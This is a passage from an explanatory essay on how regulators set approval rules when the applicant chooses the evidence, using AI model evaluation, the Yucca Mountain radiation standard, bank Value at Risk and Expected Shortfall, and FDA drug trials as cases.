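| t = 0.7, median rule | 0% | 30% | 60% |
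| t = 0.7, 5% rule | 0% | 30% | 31.6% |

A 5% rule protects the regulator against the developer much better than against a hostile evaluator. Under that rule, the regulator refuses any model it knows little about, so a hostile evaluator that controls testing can block every model by running no tests. This matters less if the developer can also submit evidence, which it has a strong incentive to do.

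### Why a stricter rule draws out better tests

To compare the rules, suppose the regulator scores 1 for approving a safe model, −1 for approving an unsafe one, and 0 for refusing a model. With t = 0.7, its average score under full disclosure is 0.3. Under a 5% rule it is 0.3 − 0.016, or about 0.284. Under a median rule it is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as refusing every model.

With these scores, the median rule still gives the best decision after every result. But as in the prosecutor's example, the developer knows this and designs a test where a pass is just enough evidence to justify approval.

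If the regulator commits to a 5% rule before the developer chooses its test, the old test with a pass mark of 0.4 no longer leads to any approvals, so the developer has to raise the pass mark to 0.684. The regulator benefits from the better evidence and hardly ever has to refuse a model it would have liked to approve.

To gain from testing, the regulator must be stricter than its own interests require after each result. Suppose approving an unsafe model is 19 times as bad as approving a safe one is good. The 5% rule is then the best decision after each result, but the developer's best test again leaves the regulator with no net benefit (0.3 − 19 × 0.0158 = 0). A 1% rule would give it about 0.24.

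Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, study this kind of commitment in general. Their decision-maker first announces a rule, which may depend on both the sender's choice of test and the result. They call a rule "myopic" if it always takes the best action given the current belief. In the worst case, a myopic rule loses the entire value of full information, compared with what the decision-maker could have achieved by knowing the sender's aims and available tests. In the example, that value is 0.3, and the regulator loses all of it under the median rule.

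If a regulator knows exactly which tests the developer can run, it can do even better. It can announce that it will refuse the model unless the developer runs the most informative test, and then decide on the merits. Bergemann and colleagues show that this punitive rule secures the best result that the available tests allow. But the rule depends heavily on knowing which tests are available, because a regulator that demands a test the developer cannot run will refuse every model.

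### Two objections to strictness

The regulator may not be able to commit credibly to a stricter standard. Suppose a developer ignores the 5% rule and submits a test that leaves the regulator 80% sure the model is safe. The rule requires the regulator to refuse, but approving the model has an expected score of 0.6. If the developer expects the regulator to give in, it will offer the weakest test the regulator would eventually accept, and the regulator will again score 0. A stricter standard works only if the regulator will refuse models it believes are probably safe, even if the developer and its customers protest. Writing the standard into law, or applying it to a long series of models, would make it harder for the regulator to give in.

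The other objection is that no available test may be accurate enough. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) analyzes an approval problem with two states and a test that is equally accurate for good and bad cases. Its formulas imply that if 30% of models are safe and the regulator needs even odds of safety, a test must be at least 70% accurate for the regulator to approve any model. If the regulator accepts at most a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, the test must be about 97.8% accurate. With a test that is only 95% accurate, a pass raises the probability of safety from 30% to 89%, which is below the required 95%, so the regulator refuses every model, including the safe ones.

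The median rule is no answer to this, because the developer can make the 95% test less accurate until a pass means only even odds. A regulator would do better to ask for slightly less than the best test can deliver. The table shows its average score if the developer can blur any test it has:

| Best available test | Median rule | 89% confidence required | 95% confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
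| Perfect | 0 | 0.263 | 0.284 |
| 95% accurate | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the regulator isn't sure how good the tests are, 89% looks like the safer requirement. It does 0.021 worse than 95% if a perfect test exists and 0.25 better if the best test is 95% accurate. Developers could meet the 95% requirement by running the imperfect test twice and reporting success only if the model passes both times, but this requires the errors in the two runs to be largely independent.

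Developers usually know more than regulators about which tests are possible, and they have a reason to withhold that knowledge. In Gan and Li's example, 42% of models pass a test that is 70% accurate, 34% pass one that is 90% accurate, and 30% pass a perfect one. If the regulator picks the best test it is shown and approves whenever the odds that a model is safe are at least even, a developer with a very good test has a better chance of approval if it hides that test.

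One remedy is to fix the number of approvals in advance. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate such a quota with a chief executive who orders every division to cut 10% of its staff, regardless of evaluations. A manager who wants a large division can no longer protect it by rating everyone highly, and may as well identify the weakest employees honestly. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a quota minimizes the worst-case loss when the decision-maker knows neither the sender's bias nor which tests the sender has available. The proof assumes that the sender cares at least a little about good decisions, and that its bias concerns only how often each action is taken. If the bias can also depend on the true state, a quota is still best, but it must be the quota that suits the least informative test.

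The rule that Gan and Li derive for their approval problem combines a quota with a minimum standard. The regulator offers the same approval rate to every developer with a good enough test, but never approves a model that is more likely unsafe than safe. Under a quota alone, a regulator that promised to approve 30% of models and then received worthless evidence would have to choose at random, and 70% of its approvals would be unsafe. Under the combined rule, a developer with a better test gets no more approvals than others, but it no longer loses approvals by revealing it, and the regulator can use the extra accuracy to choose which models to approve.

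### Restricting the tests

A regulator could restrict the developer's choice of test instead of changing its own decision rule. A natural requirement is that the test involve no randomness and never give a safer model a worse result than a less safe one. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk call such tests monotone in *On Monotone Persuasion*. They note that a bank regulator may be unable to use a stress test that randomizes scores or gives weaker banks higher ones.

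When safety varies continuously, this requirement does not protect an approval threshold, because the easy exam with a pass mark of 0.4 is already monotone. It can help if safety comes in a few distinct levels. Suppose the levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are equally common and t is 0.7. Under a 5% rule, a developer allowed to randomize could raise approvals from 40% to 42.1%. With a monotone test, it must pass all the models at 0.5 or none of them. Passing them all would make a third of the passing models unsafe, so its best option is to pass only the safe ones. Under a median rule, however, it can pass every model at 0.3 or above and reach the maximum of 80%.

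Kolotilin and colleagues prove their results about monotone tests for decision-makers who act on the mean and designers whose reward varies smoothly with that mean. These conditions fit a developer selling to many customers, each with its own required level, better than a developer facing a single regulator.

Their own application is to a government that wants the support of citizens with different standards. Each news outlet endorses the government if the government's quality is above the outlet's cutoff, so an outlet works like a pass/fail test. When citizens' standards cluster around a single peak, the government permits the lenient outlets and censors the demanding ones. When society is polarized and there is initially an outlet for every possible cutoff, the government censors all of them or permits only a single moderate one.

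A regulator could also require a minimum amount of information. Augias and Uhe (2025) study this requirement in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, again for decisions based on the mean. In their example, the sender's reward rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as the mean increases. Without the requirement, this sender reveals the exact state up to some cutoff and pools all states above it. Augias and Uhe prove that a higher minimum raises the cutoff, so the sender reveals more states exactly.

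With a single approval threshold, it matters a lot where the required information lies. Suppose the regulator uses a median rule with t = 0.7 and requires every developer to report whether its model passes a standard exam. The developer may also run its own tests.

| Pass mark of the standard exam | Highest approval rate | Approved and unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 15% |
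| 0.7 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 45% | 15% |

An exam with a pass mark of 0.2 has no effect, because the models that fail it had no chance of approval anyway. An exam at 0.55 stops the developer from getting models between 0.4 and 0.55 approved. An exam at 0.85 is just as useful because it identifies the safest models, so the developer can no longer hide unsafe ones among them.

Grading products by rank is another way to keep the developer from controlling the pass mark. Agrawal, Feng and Tang (2026), in *Simple and Robust Quality Disclosure*, examine badges such as "top 10%", which online marketplaces give to sellers. The quantiles here refer to a product's rank among other products, not to a regulator's belief. The best set of five rank-based grades guarantees a platform at least 91.71% of the revenue it would earn from a disclosure policy tailored to the market. Five equal grades guarantee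 83%. No finite set of fixed quality thresholds can guarantee more than half. The best grades are narrower at the top, where telling products apart is worth more.

Agrawal and colleagues measure revenue rather than safety, so their percentages do not apply to approvals, but the effect of rank-based grades on approvals is easy to calculate. With t = 0.7 and five equal grades, the fourth grade covers levels 0.6 to 0.8 and has a median of 0.7. Under a median rule, the regulator approves the top two grades, which is 40% of models, and a quarter of those approvals are wrong. With ten grades, one boundary falls at 0.7 and no approval is wrong. These figures hold only while the regulator is right about how safety levels are distributed across all models. If a new generation of models is less safe overall, a five-grade system will still give a fifth of them the top grade, because the grades are based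 on rank.

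## The Yucca Mountain nuclear waste rule: median replaced by mean

Under a median rule, it makes no difference how far an unsafe case falls short of the required level. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall cannot exceed 1, but some harms have no such limit. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a median rule for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository, where the worst projected radiation doses were many times the typical one. In 2008 it chose the mean instead.

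### Who made the projections and who judged them

The repository was to hold spent nuclear fuel and other highly radioactive waste about 300 metres under Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert northwest of Las Vegas. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* explains that Congress divided responsibility for such a site among three federal agencies in 1982. EPA sets the safety standard, the Department of Energy (DOE) builds and runs the repository, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether to license it. DOE also made the projections that NRC would use to judge its application.

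Nobody can measure a dose someone will receive in 500,000 years, so DOE simulated the repository about 300 times. In each run, a computer drew a value for every uncertain quantity, such as the speed of the groundwater, from a range DOE considered possible. It then calculated the yearly dose for a hypothetical person living near the site and drinking the local water. Every run counts equally, so for any future date the doses form a distribution, which serves as a belief about harm. Lower values are better here, so the median or mean has to be at or below the limit.

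EPA's first standard, issued in 2001, limited the mean dose to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. The average American receives about 300 millirem of radiation a year from natural sources. A 1992 law required the standard to be "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had found no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years and wanted compliance tested at the time of greatest risk, which might be hundreds of thousands of years away. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because it departed from that advice.

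EPA's proposed replacement, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005), kept the old limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 350 millirem on the median dose from then until a million years after the repository closed. The final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered the later limit to 100 millirem and applied it to the mean dose.

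### Why EPA proposed the median

EPA was worried that a few runs with very high doses could pull the mean far above most of the other runs. Modellers who are unsure of a quantity often choose a pessimistic value, and when they do this for many quantities at once, the pessimism compounds and the resulting dose may be physically very improbable. At some dates in DOE's projections, more than 95% of the runs gave a dose below the mean.

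EPA also considered the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the doses and so gives high values less influence. Unlike the median, however, this average can be distorted by tiny doses and can't be calculated if any dose is exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm. A computer can report a dose of 10⁻²⁰ millirem, which is effectively zero, but its logarithm is −20, and no realistic high dose could offset it.

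DOE supported the proposal. EPA's *Response to Comments* (2008) includes DOE's example of two equally likely runs with doses of 1,000 and 0.001 millirem. The first has nearly a million times as much influence on the mean as the second. DOE added that the most extreme doses come from runs that draw many values from the far ends of their ranges, where scientists often have the least confidence. It concluded that the mean is more uncertain than the median.

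International reviewers had already criticized the mean that DOE reported. They said it was not a true mean because DOE had mixed deliberately cautious assumptions with statistical ones.

The comparison with the 95th percentile is weaker evidence than it looks. It came from projections in which a volcanic eruption or drilling disturbed the repository early on, but EPA wanted to use the median only after 10,000 years. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a critic of the proposal, pointed out that the highest doses in that later period came mainly from ordinary corrosion and water flow. In the projections of those processes, the peak of the 95th percentile was more than four times the peak of the mean.

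### What the mean has to do with health

EPA assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, so a person's overall risk depends on the mean of the possible doses. Suppose three runs are equally likely and give doses of 0, 200 and 1,600 millirem. The exposed person's overall chance of cancer is the same as if the dose were certain to be 600, the mean. The median is 200, and it would still be 200 if the highest run gave 16,000.

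David Kocher, who commented on the proposal, argued that a safety measure should rise as uncertainty grows. He expected the doses to be roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. When the 95th percentile is 1,000 times the 5th, σ is about 2.1 and the mean is about nine times the median. When it is 10,000 times the 5th, the mean is about 50 times the median. So if two repositories have the same median dose, the one with more uncertain doses looks worse under a mean rule but the same under a median rule.

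DOE also expected lognormal doses, but it saw the mean's sensitivity to the tail as a defect. Kocher saw the possible high doses as part of the risk, while DOE attributed them largely to ignorance. But ignorance about high doses is a poor reason to approve a repository. To deal with implausible runs, Kocher wanted NRC to examine those with the highest doses and decide whether they were reasonable. Under a median rule, the size of those doses doesn't affect the result, whether or not anyone has examined the runs.

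The State of Nevada, which opposed the repository, argued that it would pass even if 149 of 300 runs projected the death of all the nearby residents, as long as the other 151 gave doses below 350 millirem.

Rare disasters have even less effect on a median. EPA's rule covers events with a chance of at least 1 in 100 million per year, or about 1% over a million years. An event at that minimum would occur in about three of the 300 runs. Even if all three doses were lethal, the median would move up by at most three places in the ranking of the other runs.

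### The accusation that EPA fitted the rule to the site

The choice between median and mean could have decided whether the repository passed. Kevin Kamps of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, reported figures from one set of DOE's projections in his comments to EPA. Nevada used another set in its *2005 NV comments on Proposed 40 CFR 197*.

| Figures from | Peak median dose (millirem a year) | Peak mean dose (millirem a year) | Median limit of 350 | Mean limit of 350 | Mean limit of 100 |
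|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamps | about 200 | about 600 | pass | fail | fail |
| Nevada | about 300 | about 900 | pass | fail | fail |

DOE made these projections years before it applied for a licence in June 2008, so they do not show how the application would have fared.

Nevada officials accused EPA of "statistical gerrymandering" and of tailoring the standard to fall just above DOE's projections. They noted that the 350-millirem limit was close to DOE's projection of 300. They also said an EPA official had told them at a meeting in April 2005 that the agency was not considering a 15-millirem limit for the whole period because it was "not implementable". They took this to mean that Yucca Mountain could not meet it.

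EPA had a different explanation for the 350 limit. It was the estimated difference in natural radiation between Colorado and Amargosa Valley, a community near the site. Under that limit, a valley resident's total exposure from natural radiation and the repository would be no higher than what some Americans already receive.

EPA cited DOE's projections in its proposal, so it could have known which statistic would favour the repository. The project's opponents claimed that EPA chose the statistic to get the site licensed, but the public record doesn't establish that motive, and EPA gave technical reasons for its choice. The accusation also differs from Bayesian persuasion, in which the applicant would choose its tests to suit the rule, because the opponents said EPA had fitted the rule to known evidence.

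### Why EPA switched to the mean

EPA had written in its proposal that the Academy did not recommend a particular statistic. Commenters pointed to page 123 of the Academy's report, which recommends "that the mean values of calculations be the basis for comparison" with the standard. DOE replied that EPA could treat this as a policy suggestion because the Academy had given no technical reason for it, had not discussed how skewed the distribution of doses would be, and had made the remark while comparing its advice with an older 10,000-year rule.

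EPA rejected DOE's reading because the law required EPA to follow the Academy's recommendations. In the final rule, EPA told NRC to use the arithmetic mean for both periods, calling this "straightforward and clearly consistent" with the Academy's advice. In 2009, NRC completed its own regulations for the period after 10,000 years.

EPA never conceded that the median was a bad statistic. It said it did not need to respond to the technical comments on the median because it had adopted the measure the Academy recommended. So EPA abandoned the median rule for legal reasons, without settling whether the rule was sound.

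The final rule was also much stricter than the drop from 350 to 100 alone would have made it. If the mean is three times the median, as in both sets of figures above, a median limit of 350 is equivalent to a mean limit of about 1,050. In that case, the final limit was about ten times as strict, with a factor of three from the change of statistic and a factor of 3.5 from the lower number.

### What a median rule can let through

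NRC had to judge a single repository at Yucca Mountain. Suppose instead that a regulator judges many projects and the applicant chooses the test. Each project causes harm of 0, 1 or 100, with prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Before any test, the median harm is 1 and the mean is 20.5.

A regulator that requires a median harm of 0 can approve at most 60% of projects, because 30% of all projects are harmless and the approval formula for quantile rules gives a limit of 0.3/0.5. The table shows two tests that reach this limit.

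| Harm | Projects | Pass test A | Pass test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Average harm | 20.5 | 33.5 | 0.5 |

Test A passes every catastrophic project, and the 40 projects that fail it would all have caused a harm of just 1. The approved projects are worse on average than a random selection would have been. Yet half of them are harmless, so their median harm is 0 and the regulator approves them all. (The applicant can break the tie by failing slightly more of the projects with a harm of 1.)

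An applicant that cares only about the number of approvals has no reason to prefer test A to test B. An applicant that also cares about profit would prefer test A if the catastrophic projects were cheaper to build or brought in more money, and the median rule would not discourage that choice.

A regulator that requires a mean harm of at most 0.5 can also approve 60% of projects, but only with test B. With test A, it rejects the whole group that passes. Each harmless project is 0.5 below the limit and each catastrophic one is 99.5 above it, so the 30 harmless projects in every 100 can offset at most 30 × 0.5/99.5, or about 0.15, catastrophic ones. Whatever the test, the probability that a project is catastrophic and approved is therefore at most about 0.0015, compared with 0.2 under the median rule. To reach that maximum, a test would have to fail every project with a harm of 1, which would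 reduce the approval rate to about 30%.

With the uniform safety scale used earlier, an easy test still got 60% of models approved when the regulator used the mean instead of the median. Using the mean helps here because one outcome is much worse than the others.

A stricter quantile rule would also help, though less. If the regulator required at least 95% of approved projects to be harmless, it could approve at most 31.6% of projects. The remaining 5% of approved projects could all be catastrophic, which would make the average harm 5, ten times the limit under the mean rule. If the worst harm were 10,000 instead of 100, both quantile rules would still approve the same projects, while the mean rule would allow only about a hundredth as many catastrophes as before. The regulator could instead limit the average harm in the worst few per cent of outcomes, which banks call Expected Shortfall.

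### How the tail can distort a mean

In the example, the regulator knows how bad a catastrophe is and how often one occurs. For a real repository, both figures may be little more than guesses. Suppose that tests leave a project with about a 60% chance of causing no harm and a 40% chance of causing a harm of 1. Its mean harm is 0.4, so it meets the limit of 0.5. Suppose there is also a small chance of a harm of 100. The median is still 0, but the mean depends on how small that chance is. At 1 in 2,000, the mean is 0.45 and the project passes, but at 1 in 500, the mean is 0.6 and it fails. Experts could easily disagree by this much, and it might take thousands of trials to show who was right.

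A mean rule therefore gives an applicant a reason to argue for a thinner tail and opponents a reason to argue for a fatter one. The regulator needs a way to check the estimate, especially if the applicant supplies it.

An applicant might also lower the mean by claiming to know less about when doses will occur, even though uncertainty about their size raises it. Suppose each of ten runs gives 1,000 millirem a year for some period and almost nothing at other times. If the periods coincide, the mean dose peaks at 1,000. If the applicant widens the range of possible corrosion rates until no two periods overlap, the mean never rises much above 100, although every run still reaches 1,000. The median is then close to zero throughout.

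Several commenters raised this problem, which specialists call risk dilution. One commenter, John Walton, proposed averaging the highest dose from each run, whenever it occurs. That would give 1,000 millirem in both versions of the example. EPA declined because the average would combine doses to people living at very different times. In the second version, a person alive at any one time has at most a one in ten chance of receiving 1,000 millirem, so an average of 100 millirem correctly describes that person's risk. EPA left NRC to check that DOE's ranges were reasonable.

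A repository can also meet a limit on the mean dose even though it will probably exceed that limit. If six runs in ten give 120 millirem and the other four give zero, the mean is 72, which is under a limit of 100, but the median is 120, which is over it. In 1999 EPA proposed using whichever of the two was higher, so that a repository would fail in this case and also when a few runs gave doses high enough to push the mean over the limit. It dropped the idea in 2001 because it had determined that the mean would always be higher than the median in the first 10,000 years.

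The applicant's choice of which events to model can affect the result, whichever statistic the regulator uses. One commenter suggested that EPA keep the median but change the probability below which DOE could leave an event out. EPA objected to tying this cut-off to the statistic, because an analyst who wanted to show compliance could then bias the scenarios. EPA set the cut-off separately, at 1 in 100 million per year.

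## Bank capital rules and the choice of risk model

Banks have to fund part of their business with capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Since the 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their trading requires. The rule depends on a quantile, as the Yucca Mountain proposal did, but here the regulated company also supplies the model. A bank that wants to hold less capital therefore has a reason to choose a model that produces a low requirement.

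### Value at Risk

Banks call the figure Value at Risk, or VaR. A one-day 99% VaR is the smallest loss that the bank expects to exceed on no more than 1% of trading days. It is the 0.99-quantile of the next day's loss, so lower is better. Suppose a bank considers 1,000 equally likely days for each of two portfolios:

| Days out of 1,000 | Loss on portfolio A | Loss on portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| 975 | under $10 million | under $10 million |
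| 15 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $12 million | $500 million |

Both portfolios have a VaR of $10 million, because both lose more than that on exactly 1% of days.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) explain in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* how a bank's VaR determines the capital it must hold. The bank typically multiplies its one-day VaR by the square root of 10 to estimate a ten-day VaR, then multiplies that by a number between 3 and 4. With a multiplier of 3, each portfolio requires about $95 million of capital, although one bad day on portfolio B would cost the bank more than five times that amount.

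Supervisors check the model by counting exceptions, the days when the trading loss exceeded the reported VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three a year. The multiplier stays at 3 if the bank had four or fewer exceptions in the past year, then rises in steps with each further exception until it reaches 4 at ten or more.

A count this small can't reliably catch a bank that slightly understates its risk. Suppose daily losses are independent and follow a bell curve, and a bank reports 90% of its correct VaR, which immediately lowers the capital it must hold. Over 250 trading days, the bank has about a 52% chance of staying at four exceptions or fewer and so avoiding a penalty, compared with 89% for a bank that reports its VaR accurately.

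### JPMorgan's new model in January 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. By early 2012, its London traders held enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the office's value at risk (VaR) exceeded its internal limit in January 2012. The bank introduced a new VaR model at the end of that month, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions.

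In April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million. The trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

Part of the drop came from a spreadsheet error. The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the spreadsheet divided changes in certain rates by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so these changes looked half as large as they were. Staff had started work on the new model before the January breach and believed that the old one overstated risk. But the office was also pressing for approval when a lower figure would end the breach, so it had little reason to question a low result.

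Even a correct VaR would not have predicted the $6.2 billion loss, because the published figure covered a single day at 95% confidence and the losses built up over months. The episode shows how much a change of model can move a reported quantile while the risk stays the same, but the limit was the bank's own, not a regulator's capital requirement.

### Whether banks short of capital understate their risk

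Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but if its model is accurate, it should still have exceptions on only 1% of days. The number of exceptions should therefore not depend on how much capital the bank has.

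When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. The quarterly average was 0.54. This estimate accounts for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter.

The obvious alternative explanation is the financial crisis. Exceptions averaged 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009, and the banks with the worst models may also have lost the most capital. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the penalty threshold. A bank with five exceptions already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

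This evidence isn't conclusive, because a bank with a poor model is more likely to be above the threshold. But there is no obvious reason for model quality to drop sharply between the fourth exception and the fifth. Low equity was also a stronger predictor of exceptions above the threshold than below it, which fits a motive to save capital better than it fits incompetence.

Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, examined the models themselves, using disclosures from 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019. Three permitted choices affected the reported VaR:

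- Banks that simulated random market movements reported about 10% more risk than banks that used other methods, such as replaying past price changes.
- Banks that scaled up a one-day figure reported about 13% more than banks that calculated the ten-day figure directly.
- Banks that used more than the required one year of past data reported about 50% more than banks that used the minimum.

The last figure is the least reliable because only one bank changed its data period during the study. The figure therefore comes almost entirely from comparing different banks, which may also differ in other ways.

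Banks with little equity were on average about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. The softer choices had no economically significant effect on a bank's chance of a penalty, because most banks had so few exceptions in normal times that they could have more without being penalized. In a later version, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) add that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less.

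Supervisors seem to limit this behaviour when they examine a model. Low-equity banks were no more likely than others to get a looser model approved, and where there were more supervisors per bank, banks with little capital chose models more like those of other banks. The banks disclosed 252 larger model changes that their supervisors had approved, and about 60% of these reduced the capital requirement. That share alone proves little, since a better model can also give a lower figure.

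The cleanest comparison comes from lending. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) draws on German records of business loans after new rules in 2007 let banks use their own estimates of default risk in calculating capital requirements. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted the new approach, and they moved their loans onto it in stages. So for several years, one bank's estimate for a company could affect that bank's capital requirement while another bank's estimate for the same company did not.

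Banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower for the same company in the same year when the estimates affected required capital. Interest rates on those loans were no lower, which suggests that the banks knew how risky the borrowers were. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the required capital on loans under the new approach by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

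A company's estimated default probability hardly changed when its existing loan moved to the new approach. The worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues interpret their results as banks using the discretion that the rules gave them, not as outright fraud.

### How choosing a model differs from choosing a test

In Bayesian persuasion, the regulator sees the test and its result and forms its own belief. Under the capital rules, the bank also supplies the belief, because its VaR describes future losses according to a model the bank picked. The regulator may not know which other models the bank tried or why it rejected them.

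Suppose a bank builds ten equally good models whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10%. If it reports the lowest of the ten VaR figures, that figure will be about 15% too low on average. The regulator could examine the chosen model and find nothing wrong with it. Reporting only the lowest figure is selective disclosure, and the limits on posterior quantiles do not apply to it.

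Counting exceptions helps to tell the two apart. If a bank uses an accurate model and chooses only how much information to put into it, its losses will exceed its 99% VaR on about 1% of days, whatever it chooses. So this choice can't explain why exceptions rise after a bank loses equity.

A bank can still lower its VaR without breaking this condition. Suppose that on half of all days its portfolio has a 1.5% chance of losing $100 million, on the other half it has no chance of a loss, and the bank can tell in advance which kind of day it will be. A model that uses this information gives a VaR of $100 million on the risky days and zero on the safe ones, for an average of $50 million. A model without it gives a 0.75% chance of a loss every day, which is below 1%, so the VaR is always zero. Pooling the two kinds of day hides the risk, and the bank will still have fewer exceptions than the rule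 allows.

### From Value at Risk to Expected Shortfall

The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, proposed replacing VaR in May 2012, the month JPMorgan restated its figure. The trade publication GlobalCapital argued in *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* that reform or replacement was overdue. The Committee objected mainly that VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it might be. Its revised standard, completed in 2019, uses Expected Shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

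The two portfolios have the same VaR, but their Expected Shortfall, measured over the worst 2.5% of days (25 in 1,000), is $10.8 million for portfolio A and $206 million for portfolio B. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost the same, with Expected Shortfall at 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 2.33. Switching to Expected Shortfall therefore mainly affects portfolios with unusually large rare losses.

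Expected Shortfall also removes the advantage of pooling risky days with safe ones. For simplicity, this comparison uses the average loss on the worst 1% of days. The model that separates the two kinds of day gives $100 million on risky days and zero on safe ones, an average of $50 million. The model that pools them gives $75 million every day, because three quarters of its worst 1% consists of $100 million losses.

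The same holds for any portfolio. The worst 1% of risky days and the worst 1% of safe days together make up 1% of all days, and the worst 1% of all days must be at least as bad on average. So a bank with an accurate model can't reduce its average Expected Shortfall by leaving information out. A bank can still reduce the figure by using an inaccurate model, so it is important to check the model's accuracy.

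### The difficulty of checking Expected Shortfall

A supervisor can check a VaR just by counting exceptions, the days when losses exceed it. To check an Expected Shortfall, the supervisor also needs to know how large the losses on those days are, and at the 2.5% level there are only about six such days a year.

A hypothetical portfolio C loses $5 billion on one day in 1,000 and $10 million on another 24 of those days. Its Expected Shortfall is about $210 million, close to portfolio B's. But a year of 250 trading days has a 78% chance of not including the $5 billion loss. In that case, a model that only replays the past year would put the Expected Shortfall at around $10 million, and the year's results would seem to confirm it. Mariathasan and colleagues make the related point that Expected Shortfall is more sensitive than VaR to the length of the data period, so one year may no longer be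 enough.

Expected Shortfall also faces a mathematical objection. A supervisor can compare VaR models by scoring their forecasts with a penalty that is lowest on average when the bank reports the true quantile. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that no penalty works this way for Expected Shortfall alone. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that one does exist if the bank reports VaR and Expected Shortfall together.

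The Basel standard still uses VaR to check models and to set the extra capital charge when a bank has too many exceptions. It bases Expected Shortfall on a period of severe market stress, so a calm year can't determine the requirement by itself. These measures answer much of the practical objection, but counting exceptions won't detect a bank that estimates the quantile correctly and understates the losses beyond it.

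Partly for this reason, the wider Basel reforms rely less on the banks' models. An "output floor" prevents a bank's models from reducing its total risk figure below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. The floor limits what a bank can gain from a lenient model even if nobody can prove that the model is wrong.

Countries have adopted the market-risk standard at different speeds. Canada and Japan began applying it by 2024. In 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU start to January 2027, and the Bank of England proposed delaying the part on banks' own models to January 2028. US regulators proposed in 2023 to stop large banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk but still allow them for market risk. They issued a new package of proposed capital rules on 19 March 2026, according to a summary published by Columbia Law School.

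## Drug approval: trials run by the company that wants the licence

Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to run clinical trials and send the results to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA forms its own belief from those results, so drug approval is closer to Bayesian persuasion than bank regulation is. But trials are expensive, and a company can stop them partway.

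### A company that decides when to stop

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a drug that is either good or bad. The company and the regulator start with the same belief about which it is. Both see the research results as they gradually arrive, and update their shared belief. The company pays for all the research and earns a fixed amount from approval, whether or not the drug is good. The regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. Delay makes approval worth less to both.

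The company applies when the chance that the drug is good reaches an upper limit, and gives up when it falls to a lower one. The company always chooses the lower limit. The upper limit is the approval standard, which depends on who can commit to what. Henry and Ottaviani link three arrangements to stages in US history:

- The company can apply only once, and the regulator must say yes or no. The company then stops its research as soon as approval is no worse for the regulator than refusal. In the early 1900s, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research.
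- The regulator can keep asking for more research. The standard then rises. Congress moved towards this arrangement in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people.
- The regulator can fix its standard before the research starts. It then chooses one between the other two. FDA gained this power in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

If research and delay cost almost nothing, the first arrangement gives nearly the same result as the prosecutor's example, where a 30% prior led to a 60% conviction rate. Unlike the prosecutor, the company doesn't have to commit to a plan in advance, because at every moment its best choice is to stop if the odds that the drug is good reach even, and otherwise to continue until the drug is almost certainly bad.

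### What a higher standard costs

When research is expensive, a higher standard makes the company give up sooner, and some of the drugs it abandons are good. Suppose 30% of drugs are good, delay costs nothing, and the regulator scores 1 for approving a good drug and −1 for approving a bad one. Suppose also that research costs just enough for a company facing a 50% standard to give up when the chance falls to 10%. Henry and Ottaviani's model then implies these results:

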